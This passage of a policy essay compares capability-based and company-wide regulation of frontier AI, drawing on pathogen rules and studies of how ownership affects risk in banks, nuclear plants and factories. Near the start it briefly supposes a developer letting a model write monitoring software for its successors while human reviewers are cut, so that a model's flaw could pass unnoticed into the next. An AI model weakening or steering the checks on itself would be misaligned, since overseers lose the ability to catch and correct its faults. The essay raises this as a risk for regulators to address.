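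The test that Borio and colleagues use to choose between rules transfers better to AI. For each danger, a regulator can ask whether it depends on what else the company does. AI also raises the question of whether the danger spreads when someone copies the model, which hardly comes up in banking.

| Danger | Depends on the rest of the company? | Travels with a copied model? | Suitable rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
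| A model with published weights helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Yes | Capability test before release |
| AI models carry out a developer's research with little human review | Yes | Mostly not | Inspection of the whole company |
| A spy steals an unreleased model | Yes, until the theft | Yes, after the theft | Company-wide security, stricter for more dangerous models |
| A faulty update disrupts thousands of businesses that use one developer's service | Partly | No | Reliability standards that rise with usage |

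Automated research is the closest match to AIG. Suppose a developer gives a model access to its training computers, lets it write software for monitoring its successors, and cuts the staff who review that software. Each decision might be defensible alone, but together they could let a flaw in one model pass unnoticed into the next. Testing the first model would not reveal this risk. Someone would have to examine both how the company uses the model and who checks its work, much as a bank examiner looks at loans and funding together.

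Published models are more like mortgages that a bank sells to investors. After the sale, the bank's capital requirement no longer protects the loan's owner, but a loan-to-value limit has already made the loan safer. A capability test before publication would work similarly. Testing beforehand matters more for models, because a bank can sell each loan only once, whereas anyone with a published model can copy it. Supervising the original developer cannot control what those people do next, and a small developer's model is as easy to copy as a large one's.

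Developer size is therefore a better trigger for regulating some AI risks than others. An outage at a developer with a larger market share would cut off service to more businesses, just as the failure of a larger bank tends to do more damage. But the danger of a model that can help make biological weapons does not depend on the size of its developer.

Borio and colleagues suggest that large technology companies put their financial services in a separate subsidiary, so that financial rules don't spread to the rest of the business. Regulators could ask Alphabet to do the same with frontier AI, but the AI subsidiary would still need the parent's data centres and would supply models to Alphabet's search engine and other products. Rules for the subsidiary alone would not cover dangers that arise from those links.

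FSOC's history is also a reason to be cautious about rules that rely on officials to name companies or models one at a time. Its four designations took years of work and all ended within a few years, while the scoring formula for global banks still produces a list every November. The European Commission's power to designate individual AI models will likewise matter only if officials are willing to use it and can defend their decisions in court.

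## Rules for dangerous pathogens and who must follow them

An American laboratory that keeps Ebola virus must register with the federal government, whether it belongs to a company, a university or the Army. But the rules on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous apply only to organisations that take federal research money. The United States therefore has a capability-based system and an entity-based system for closely related hazards, and each has missed things the public would have expected it to catch.

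### The Select Agent Program

Congress built the stricter system in stages. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous organisms. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people, and Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses such organisms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting Select Agent Program.

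The rules apply to a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. At the end of 2024 the list had more than 60 entries, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, but hybrids of it that carry virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus are. A laboratory can ask the program to exclude a weakened strain, and if the program agrees, anyone may work with that strain outside the rules.

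Once an institution wants to hold something on the list, the duties cover its buildings, staff and records. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the process in its annual report for 2024:

1. The institution applies, naming the agents, the rooms, the work it plans and everyone who will have access.
2. The FBI checks those people against criminal, immigration and other records.
3. Inspectors visit, and the program issues a certificate only after the institution has met all the requirements.
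4. The institution renews its registration at least every three years and gets approval before it receives an agent from elsewhere.
5. It reports any theft, loss or release immediately.

In the terms used for AI laws, these rules have a capability trigger and entity-wide content. The type of owner matters in one small respect, because the FBI checks nongovernmental institutions as well as their staff, but does not check government bodies themselves.

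The staff check is fairly crude. In 2024 it led the program to refuse access to 18 people, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of serious criminal convictions. It can't detect a grudge or a mental breakdown. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He kept his access to anthrax for several years after the program began, and died before any trial. Institutions that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must now also assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. Just over half of registered institutions hold a Tier 1 agent.

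Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories can come under the rules when a patient's sample turns out to contain a listed organism. They don't need to have registered in advance, but they must notify the program and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024, registered and unregistered laboratories sent the program 1,484 reports of agents found in diagnosis or verification.

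Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that AI developers would have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities in their models. Hospitals have less incentive to avoid looking for dangerous pathogens, because their doctors need a diagnosis to treat the patient. An AI developer, however, can sell a model without finding out whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### Rules attached to federal research money

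The United States has no single law on laboratory safety. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), a survey for Congress, covers the Select Agent Program and several separate guidelines and policies, many of which bind a laboratory only because of who funds it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued the oldest of these rules, its guidelines on work with genetically engineered or synthetic DNA and RNA. An institution that accepts NIH support for such work must set up a biosafety committee and report serious accidents. In August 2026, NIH proposed a broader replacement that would also cover unmodified organisms that cause human disease. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding, so a laboratory that takes no NIH money would still not have to follow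 the policy. The public comment period ended on October 19.

Another set of policies deals with research that someone could misuse, or that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined several earlier policies into one, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Whether it covered an experiment depended partly on a list of agents and partly on the kind of result the experiment might produce.

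On May 5, 2025, one day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told officials to write a replacement within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. NIH explained in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would end or suspend existing projects. The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

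The United States Government (2026) policy abandons the list of agents. An experiment now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim to achieve, actually achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Second, it must be capable of causing significant harm to society, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The government will not fund research that meets both conditions.

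Researchers judge whether their own proposals might meet the definition and attest to their answer in writing. If a project might meet it, a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyses the project's risks and benefits. An independent federal panel then reviews any such project that an agency is considering for funding. The panel can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers answered no. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years.

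Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment to make an avian influenza virus spread more easily between mammals, and the experiment meets the policy's definition. The table shows how the laboratory's obligations depend on who funds the experiment.

| Laboratory and source of money | July 2026 research policy | Select Agent Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University, using a federal grant | Not allowed | Must register |
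| Same university, using a donor's money | Must identify the work and report it every year | Must register |
| Company with no federal funding | "Strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight | Must register |

The university's federal grants bring its privately funded work partly under the policy, much as one large training run can bring all of an AI developer's work under company-wide rules. But the policy doesn't forbid the donor-funded experiment. The company may also run the experiment, although ignoring the government's advice could count against a later application for federal money.

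The Select Agent Program covers all three laboratories because avian influenza is on its list, but it mainly regulates how safely and securely they keep and handle the virus. It requires special approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug, but not for making a virus more transmissible. Its broader coverage therefore does not help control that kind of experiment.

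Neither system covers all the ways research might contribute to a new pathogen. The July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as designing new organisms with software, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The policy does apply if a funded laboratory proposes to make an organism designed this way.

### What applies in December 2026

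The new policy has replaced the 2024 one, but agencies must write detailed guidance before it can fully operate. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives them 120 days, which ended on November 17, although another passage in the policy allows 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed NIH's requirements as pending. Until NIH issues them, projects it has identified as potentially dangerous remain paused.

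*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that these projects carry the risks the policy is meant to prevent. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

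ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, takes the opposite view. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The critics have the better argument on clarity, because a researcher can look up whether an organism is on a list but has to guess whether officials will think an experiment could seriously harm society. But the new definition can cover an organism nobody has thought to list.

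Extending the ban to privately funded research would require a statute, as the policy acknowledges, and not just a new funding condition. The policy leaves other ways of managing the risks to a working group of federal agencies.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and many refrigerators and freezers of biological samples. The laboratory belonged to Prestige Biotech, a private company that dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. CDC staff who visited in May 2023 found containers labelled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and hepatitis viruses.

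Prestige had no federal research grant, so neither NIH's guidelines nor the research policies of the time applied to it. Local officials used their health and building powers to close the laboratory. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran it with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to regulators, but not with keeping the samples.

The Reedley case is often used to argue against funding triggers, and it does show that they miss private companies. It also shows a limit of the hazard list. The CDC reported no evidence of select agents, and HIV and hepatitis viruses are not on the list. A House committee later criticised the agency for relying on labels without testing the samples, some of which were unlabelled. Local officials had also found a freezer marked "Ebola". If it had held Ebola virus, the company would have committed a serious crime by failing to register, but the registration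 requirement would not have helped inspectors find a company that chose to hide.

The July 2026 policy would probably have made little difference even if it had applied to every private laboratory, because storing samples and making test kits isn't gain-of-function research. NIH's draft biosafety policy covers a wider range of dangerous organisms and would suit this case better, but only if Congress applied similar rules to laboratories without NIH funding. A register of all laboratories that handle infectious organisms would have let local officials check whether the warehouse was listed, but it would also cover thousands of ordinary hospitals and companies, most of which pose little risk.

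The CDC has proposed requiring anyone who discovers an unregistered select agent to report it immediately. This would help when the discoverer knows what the organism is. In Reedley, a city employee found the laboratory, and federal officials later disagreed about whether anyone had looked closely enough.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

By contrast, Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah that tests defences against biological weapons, had registered with the Select Agent Program. Its staff had to pass FBI checks, and federal inspectors could enter its laboratories.

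Part of Dugway's job was to kill anthrax spores with radiation and send them to other laboratories, which used them to develop detectors and tests. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway had sent samples containing live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about a decade. Later counts, which included laboratories that had received the material second-hand, reached 194. Nobody fell ill, though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

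The reviewers found that the radiation had not reliably killed all the spores and that Dugway's follow-up tests used samples too small to detect the survivors. Scientists had no agreed standard for killing anthrax spores or checking that they were dead. Army investigators also blamed complacency among Dugway's leaders.

The select agent program's rules made the mistake harder to catch because they did not cover dead anthrax. Once Dugway had classified a batch as dead based on its own test, it could ship the batch without the approval and safeguards that live anthrax requires. In 2017 the program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing agents and keep records of the validation.

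Government ownership did not prevent any of this. The CDC, which helps run the program, made a similar error in 2014, when one of its Atlanta laboratories sent inadequately killed anthrax to colleagues in less secure laboratories, potentially exposing dozens of them. These cases don't show that government laboratories are worse than private ones, since the Army and CDC do a large share of the country's work with anthrax. A fair comparison would require knowing how often laboratories under each type of owner have accidents for a given amount of work.

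### Incidents by type of owner

The Select Agent Program collects much of the information needed for such a comparison. It sorts registered institutions by ownership and puts all for-profit companies, listed or not, in one commercial category. The table uses figures for the end of 2024 from the program's latest annual report.

| Type of institution | Registered | Access approvals | Approvals per institution | Approved for highest containment |
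| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University or college | 82 | 3,517 | 43 | 2 |
| State or local government | 66 | 972 | 15 | 0 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 31 | 0 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 89 | 5 |
| Private nonprofit | 12 | 752 | 63 | 1 |
| Total | 230 | 9,225 | 40 | 8 |

The approvals outnumber the 8,902 people they cover because some people work at more than one institution. The highest containment level is for organisms such as Ebola virus, which can kill and often have no good treatment.

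Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. Releases include escapes from containment and any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needle-stick or a bite from an infected animal. None of the releases made anyone ill. One of the lost agents was later found, and the other eight losses resulted from poor records, for example when a laboratory had used up or destroyed a sample without updating its inventory.

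Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases, or 36 per 100 institutions and about 9 per 1,000 people with access. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, typically when staff handled a patient's sample on an open bench before learning what was in it. Those 190 releases led to medical monitoring or treatment for 876 people, compared with 69 at registered institutions. The program has no count of the samples that unregistered laboratories handle, so their release rate is unknown. But the figures suggest that people are more likely to take precautions when they know an organism is dangerous.

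The annual report doesn't divide the 83 releases by type of owner or break down the losses in any way, so we can't calculate separate rates for companies, universities and government laboratories. If all nine losses came from registered institutions, the overall loss rate was about 4 per 100 institutions.

Even a full breakdown of releases by laboratory type would leave room for dispute over which type has the worse record, because the ranking could depend on the measure used. If, hypothetically, federal and commercial laboratories had each reported 20 releases, federal laboratories would have the worse record per institution, with 65 releases per 100 institutions against 51 for commercial ones. Commercial laboratories would have the worse record per access approval, with 16 releases per 1,000 approvals against 7, because a typical federal institution has almost three times as many people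 with access.

Neither denominator measures how much risky work people do. Someone who infects animals every day has more chances to be bitten than someone who opens a freezer twice a year. Release counts also depend on reporting habits. A laboratory that reports every torn glove will record more releases than one that reports only obvious exposures, even though it may well be safer.

Enforcement records are no better a guide. In 2015 a lawyer for the health department's inspector general told Congress that his office had found violations in 30 of the 68 cases the CDC had referred to it since 2002. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *select agent*, the office had sent notices of violation to five federal bodies, three universities and two other private organisations. Federal bodies made up half of those recipients but only 13 percent of registered institutions in 2024. That doesn't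 show they broke the rules more often, because other violators paid fines, about $2.4 million in total, and regulators may handle public bodies differently.

The program says that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no reported illness among the general public. This is a good record, but it depends on what the program regulates. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after infection with a weakened plague strain that the program had excluded from its rules.

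### The missing list for AI

The Select Agent Program shows that a rule can be triggered by a hazard and still regulate the organisation that holds it. Many of its duties would suit an AI developer with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could be required to register, vet people with access to the model's parameters, get approval before transferring the parameters and report a theft immediately. Inspectors would have far fewer organisations to visit than the 230 in this program, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

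An inventory check can reveal that a vial has been stolen, but it would be less useful for AI models because a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched. Detecting theft would depend on records of who had opened or moved the files.

The bigger obstacle is the lack of an agreed list of AI hazards to put in the trigger. Two competent laboratories will normally agree on whether a sample contains Ebola virus, but AI testers can reach different conclusions about the same model because its performance depends on the instructions, software and inference compute they give it. Even if they got the same score, they might disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much. American state laws avoid the problem by relying on compute and on each large developer's own safety framework.

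The Dugway shipments point to a related problem. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove its knowledge of pathogens, and then argue that the model no longer belongs on the list. If the developer's own test were enough to remove it, a weak test could exempt the model from every duty. This would be especially serious for a model with published parameters. A regulator would need to set the standard for such tests or have someone else repeat them.

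A regulator could start with a short list of AI hazards and add to it. A sensible first entry would be substantially helping a novice to make one of the Tier 1 agents, since governments already agree that those organisms are dangerous. The regulator could use compute as a first filter to decide which models to test. The list would need frequent revision as testing methods improved. By law, the government must review the select agent list every two years, but the Agriculture Department's latest revision, APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), has a docket number from 2019. A list of AI hazards revised that slowly would probably be out of date before it took effect.

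## What changes of ownership did to risk and safety

The Select Agent Program's records can't show whether companies have more laboratory accidents than universities or government bodies. Other industries offer better evidence. Many banks, factories and nursing homes, and about half of America's nuclear reactors, have changed owners while doing much the same work, and economists have compared their records before and after. None of these studies is about AI, but they test the assumption behind a form-based safety rule that ownership affects how much risk an organisation takes.

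### Who gains from a gamble

In theory, ownership matters mainly through risk-shifting, in which a firm takes more risk because its owners keep the gains while creditors or the public bear part of the losses.

Imagine a firm with $100 million in assets, of which $5 million came from its owners and $95 million from lenders. The firm can choose a safe project that will leave it with $101 million, or a gamble with equal chances of leaving it with $112 million or $80 million. Lenders are repaid first, and the owners never have to put in more money. Ignoring interest, the owners receive whatever exceeds $95 million, or nothing if the firm ends up with less than that.

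| Outcome | Firm's assets ($ million) | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe project | 101 | 95 | 6 |
| Gamble succeeds | 112 | 95 | 17 |
| Gamble fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 96 | 87.5 | 8.5 |

The gamble is worth $5 million less on average than the safe project. But the owners expect $8.5 million from it instead of $6 million, so they prefer it, while the lenders lose $7.5 million on average. If the owners had put in $30 million and the lenders $70 million, the owners would expect $31 million from the safe project and $26 million from the gamble, so they would choose the safe one. This is one reason bank regulators require capital.

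Lenders who expected the gamble would charge more interest or forbid it. Bank depositors have little reason to do either, because the government insures their deposits. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, explain that the interest a bank pays on deposits therefore need not reflect its risk, and the insurer bears most of the loss when the bank fails. Owners have more reason to be careful if the bank has plenty of capital or a valuable business to lose.

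A company can also shift risk onto the public without borrowing. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies whose aggressive marketing of opioids could cause harm far greater than their legal liabilities. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose only the $10 billion.

A ban on distributing profit weakens the motive to gamble. In a nonprofit, nobody could take home the $17 million if the gamble succeeded, but the managers could lose their jobs if it failed. According to Balla and colleagues, researchers expect the managers of mutual savings banks, which have no stockholders, to be cautious for this reason. But outsiders can't buy such a bank to replace managers who overpay themselves or run it badly. Even with the ban, a nonprofit's managers may want it to grow or to be first with a discovery, and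 might take large risks with other people's safety to achieve that.

### Short-term pressure and outside scrutiny

Investors in a listed company see its earnings every quarter and can sell their shares if they are disappointed. Safety spending lowers this quarter's profit, while the accident it prevents might not have happened for years, or at all. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) describes how cost-cutting contributed to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. In each of the two previous years, managers had cut a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets. Investigators concluded that the failure of the existing valve contributed to the accident.

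Having many owners may also weaken each one's sense of responsibility. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) tests a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that listed companies undergo an "amoral drift" for this reason. In a closely held private company, the few people who vote on a harmful decision are more likely to feel responsible for it.

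*Firm Ownership and Pollution* offers a theoretical argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a filter would cost a factory's owners $10 million and spare each of a million local people $20 worth of harm. A local resident who owned the whole factory would pay $10 million to avoid $20 of personal harm, but one who owned a millionth of it would pay only $10 and should vote for the filter. The filter is worth buying because its total benefit is $20 million, so in this case the small shareholder's interest matches the public's. The argument works only if small shareholders suffer the harm themselves and influence the company.

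Listing also exposes a company to more scrutiny. It must publish its accounts and any large environmental fines, and analysts study it. Supervisors can also spot signs of trouble in a listed bank's share price, according to *Are Listed Banks Riskier Than Private Banks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). If investors, customers and regulators all react to bad news, listed banks might take less risk than unlisted ones. *Testing the Strong-Form of Market Discipline* (Kwan, 2004) tested this prediction on American banks and found that they generally took more risk while their shares were publicly traded than while they were privately held.

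### Comparing changes instead of types

A simple comparison of listed and private companies gives different answers depending on the measure. In Shive and Forster's data, the average listed company emitted 4.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and the average independent private company emitted 2.3 million, but the private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue. Neither comparison shows the effect of ownership, because the two groups differ in size and a larger share of the private companies are in heavily polluting industries.

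A conversion study follows organisations that change type and compares them with similar ones that don't:

estimated effect = (change in converting firms) − (change in firms that did not convert)

Suppose factories with new owners go from 7 injuries per 100 workers to 5.5, while similar factories that kept their owners go from 7 to 6.5. The estimated effect of new ownership is the difference between the two declines, 1.5 − 0.5, or one fewer injury per 100 workers. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between the two groups and trends that affect both equally, such as safer machinery.

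The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had converted. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the conversions, but not whether they would have continued to. This is a problem because buyers choose their targets and owners choose when to sell. A conversion may also bring new managers, more debt or different prices, and the estimate then combines their effects with that of ownership. For example, a study of companies that went public doesn't isolate the effect of listing if they all replaced their chief executives in the same year.

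### Savings banks with and without stockholders

American thrifts, which are savings banks and similar lenders that mainly make home loans, are unusually good for studying legal form because some have stockholders and others are mutuals, but both kinds follow the same regulations. Mutuals have no stock, and their depositors can't sell their interest in the bank. Mutuals aren't charities, but like nonprofits, they have no shareholders to profit when a risk pays off.

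Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, studied thrifts between 1982 and 1988, during a crisis that bankrupted many of them. Profits varied more from year to year at stock thrifts than at mutuals. After mutuals converted to stock ownership, they moved more money into risky assets and their profits became more variable.

A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty 1997), followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other converted and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually ruined it. Its controlling shareholders received large payouts before it failed. Apart from those payouts, the case closely resembles the worked example.

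The main weakness of this evidence is that thrifts chose whether to convert, in a period when many were already in trouble. Balla and colleagues note that the thrift regulator lacked the resources to deal with all the insolvent thrifts, so it encouraged conversions to bring in new capital. A thrift with little capital has the most to gain from taking risks, whatever its form of ownership, so some of the thrifts that converted may have been those most likely to take more risk anyway.

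Balla and colleagues repeated the comparison for the housing boom and bust of the 2000s. They studied 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006, of which 65 failed by the end of 2013. Of the mutuals, 2.3 percent failed, compared with 11.5 percent of the stock thrifts. Some of this gap reflected differences in capital, earnings, lending and local economic conditions. After adjusting for these, they estimated that a thrift with average characteristics, including the average mix of ownership, had a 2.5 percent chance of failing, compared with about 4.4 percent for an otherwise average stock thrift.

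That adjustment may hide part of the effect of ownership. Loans to property developers were the only kind of lending that predicted failure, and stock thrifts had made more of them. Among thrifts under the main federal thrift supervisor, 55 stock thrifts but only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans, and 16 of the 55 failed. If thrifts made these loans because stockholders wanted higher returns, treating the loans as a separate cause understates ownership's effect.

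The result is limited because Balla and colleagues compared types of thrift instead of following thrifts as they converted, and for thrifts under that supervisor the adjusted gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Mutuals also tend to hold more capital because they can't easily raise it from outsiders. But the same pattern appeared in a second crisis, with different loans and a different generation of managers.

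### Listed, unlisted and state-owned banks

A bank that goes public already has stockholders, but listing lets anyone buy its shares. In *The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking*, Falato and Scharfstein (2025) measured how banks' risk changed after they went public, using the confidential risk ratings that American supervisors give to banks. They compared these banks with others that had filed to go public and then withdrew for reasons apparently unrelated to their own risk. This is much better than a comparison with unlisted banks in general, because both groups had wanted a listing.

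The banks that went public took on more risk than those that withdrew. Their performance improved in the short term but worsened later. The increase in risk was larger at banks whose investors cared more about short-term results, which suggests that pressure from the stock market was at least part of the cause. In a 2016 version of the paper, Falato and Scharfstein also compared private banks acquired by public ones with banks that were acquired without a change in listing. The banks that moved from private to public ownership again took on more risk, so the disruption of a takeover can't be the whole explanation.

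A remaining weakness is that the ratings are supervisors' judgements. A newly listed bank publishes more information, so supervisors might notice risks that already existed. The later decline in performance makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation.

Other studies of American banks found similar results. *Are listed banks riskier than private banks?* accounted for size by comparing listed banking groups small enough to be private with private ones large enough to be listed. The listed groups were riskier from 1987 to 2019. Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2026), in *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, found that listed banks expanded their mortgage lending and relaxed their standards much more than private banks during the housing boom. They attribute this to large institutional investors and to executives' pay in shares. The extra lending affected employment and consumption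 in the counties where the banks operated, including for people who had never dealt with the banks.

*Ownership structure, risk and performance in the European banking industry* (Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi, 2007) compares state-owned, mutual and privately owned banks, using data on 181 large banks in 15 European countries from 1999 to 2004. State-owned banks had worse loans and a higher risk of insolvency than the other two types. Mutual banks had better loans and less risky assets than both state-owned and privately owned banks. Replacing private shareholders with a government therefore doesn't make a bank safe.

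Iannotta and colleagues adjusted for differences between banks, countries and years, but they compared types of bank, so their results can't show that a bank would become riskier if a government bought it. Governments may take over banks that are already weak, or tell their banks to lend to struggling industries. The sample also ends before the 2008 financial crisis, which would have been a harder test.

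Who the private owners are can matter too. *Ownership structure and risk in publicly held and privately owned Banks* found that unlisted European banks took less risk when families or other banks owned larger stakes, and more when institutional investors or non-financial companies did. Among listed banks, differences between owners explained much less of the variation in risk. It is therefore hard to predict how a bank will behave just from knowing that it is private, and the same is probably true of private AI labs, which range from founder-controlled companies to ones that depend on large outside investors.

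### Nuclear plants after their sale

In the late 1990s and 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The new owners sold electricity at market prices instead of the prices regulators had set for the utilities. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) records the arguments at the time. Some policymakers feared that companies trying to maximize profit would neglect safety. Others replied that these companies would work hard to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

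A 1,000-megawatt reactor illustrates the second argument. It produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at full power, so at $50 per megawatt-hour, each day of an unplanned shutdown costs the owner $1.2 million in sales. A utility whose regulator set prices to cover its costs might have passed some of that loss on to customers.

Hausman (2014), in the published version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also generated more electricity. Her summary for a general audience more cautiously described safety as no worse. Either way, the results go against the fear that profit-seeking owners would run the reactors harder and less safely.

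The study can't separate the effects of the new owners from those of the new prices, because both arrived together. Most of the sellers were already investor-owned companies, so the sales provide little evidence about nonprofits or state developers. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that researchers have to rely on lesser events and indicators. A plant could have fewer minor problems and still be more likely to have a disaster, for example if its owner had postponed expensive work on equipment needed only in an emergency.

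Ageing may also change owners' incentives. Hausman noted that some older plants might struggle to stay profitable in the longer term. An owner who expects to run a reactor for another 30 years has more reason to maintain it than one who expects to close it in three.

### Pollution by listed and private companies

Greenhouse gas emissions are a useful test of how owners treat the public, because almost all the harm falls on other people and cutting emissions often costs money. Shive and Forster matched company accounts from 2007 to 2016 with US Environmental Protection Agency records. They divided private companies into independent ones and those owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them at a profit, usually within several years.

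Independent private companies emitted an estimated 33 percent less than listed ones, after adjusting for industry, state, year, size, debt and physical assets. Among the largest emitters, the difference was 72 percent. The independent companies also faced fewer environmental penalties in most comparisons, though this was weaker when each was matched with a similar listed company. Companies owned by private equity firms polluted about as much as listed ones.

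These effects are large, but the sample is a reason for caution. Only about 5 percent of the companies were private and independent, and those with good financial data tended to be large. In the energy industry, which produces most of the emissions, the most common kind of private company was a customer-owned cooperative, which is very different from a private AI lab with venture investors. Some of the difference also came from equipment. Among electric utilities, the estimated gap fell by half when Shive and Forster adjusted for the age of the generators, and they couldn't tell whether owners had bought newer generators to reduce pollution.

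Most of the evidence compares companies of different types, but 21 companies switched between listed and private ownership during the period. They generally emitted less while private. Shive and Forster give this little weight because so much else changes when a company goes private.

Shive and Forster also looked for the reason. Disclosure didn't seem to reduce emissions. Private companies that had to file annual reports with the securities regulator emitted more than those that didn't, perhaps because the filers included the biggest energy producers. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where the board was larger. A 10 percentage point increase in mutual fund ownership was associated with about 10 percent lower emissions. Funds may press companies to pollute less, or they may simply buy cleaner companies. Evidence that short-term pressure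 raises emissions was mixed. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news emitted more, but this relationship disappeared when Shive and Forster included all their other measures.

### Injuries, earnings targets and buyouts

A listed company's share price can fall sharply if its earnings miss analysts' forecasts by even a little. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) uses injury records from individual American workplaces to test whether managers put workers at risk to meet these forecasts. It compares companies that met or just beat their forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them, because a company that only just reaches its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so.

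Injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher in companies that only just met earnings expectations, according to OHS Insider's *New study says managers may compromise safety due earnings expectations*. Workloads had risen in these companies, and managers had made unusual cuts to easily postponed spending, which includes training and supervision. In their own summary of the study, Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers may not realise that pushing for more output can lead to injuries.

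This study supports one explanation for why listing might matter, but it doesn't show that listing does matter, because it doesn't compare listed companies with private ones. It also doesn't prove that the targets caused the injuries. A sudden rush of orders could cause more accidents at a factory and also bring in just enough profit to meet the analysts' targets, though it would less easily explain the cuts in spending.

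Cohn and colleagues studied 395 workplaces of 114 American companies that private equity firms bought and took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared how injuries changed from the four years before the buyout to the four years after.

Before the buyouts, these workplaces had 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11 to 15 percent, relative to the comparison group. The average workplace, with about 450 employees, would have had three or four fewer injuries a year. The improvement began in the second year, which makes sense if new routines take time to establish. Government inspectors who arrived without warning were also less likely to find serious violations, so the companies probably hadn't just stopped reporting injuries.

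Injuries may have fallen because the companies no longer had to meet quarterly targets. They fell further at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shares had traded frequently. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that buyers sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Other executives described closer monitoring of operations. Injuries fell less at companies that took on more debt, which fits the idea that companies cut back on safety when they are short of money, but this result was statistically weak.

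Buyouts of companies that were already private had no clear effect on injuries. That supports the explanation based on stock market pressure, which these companies did not face. However, the private sample had only 108 workplaces, and these companies may have differed from listed ones in other ways. The main result covers a small part of the companies' operations, because the government surveys only some workplaces each year. Private equity firms may also have picked companies whose operations were easy to improve, in which case a randomly chosen company wouldn't benefit as much.

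### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity had a much worse effect on nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied American homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. They used records of 4.2 million older patients on short stays, typically to recover after a hospital procedure. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

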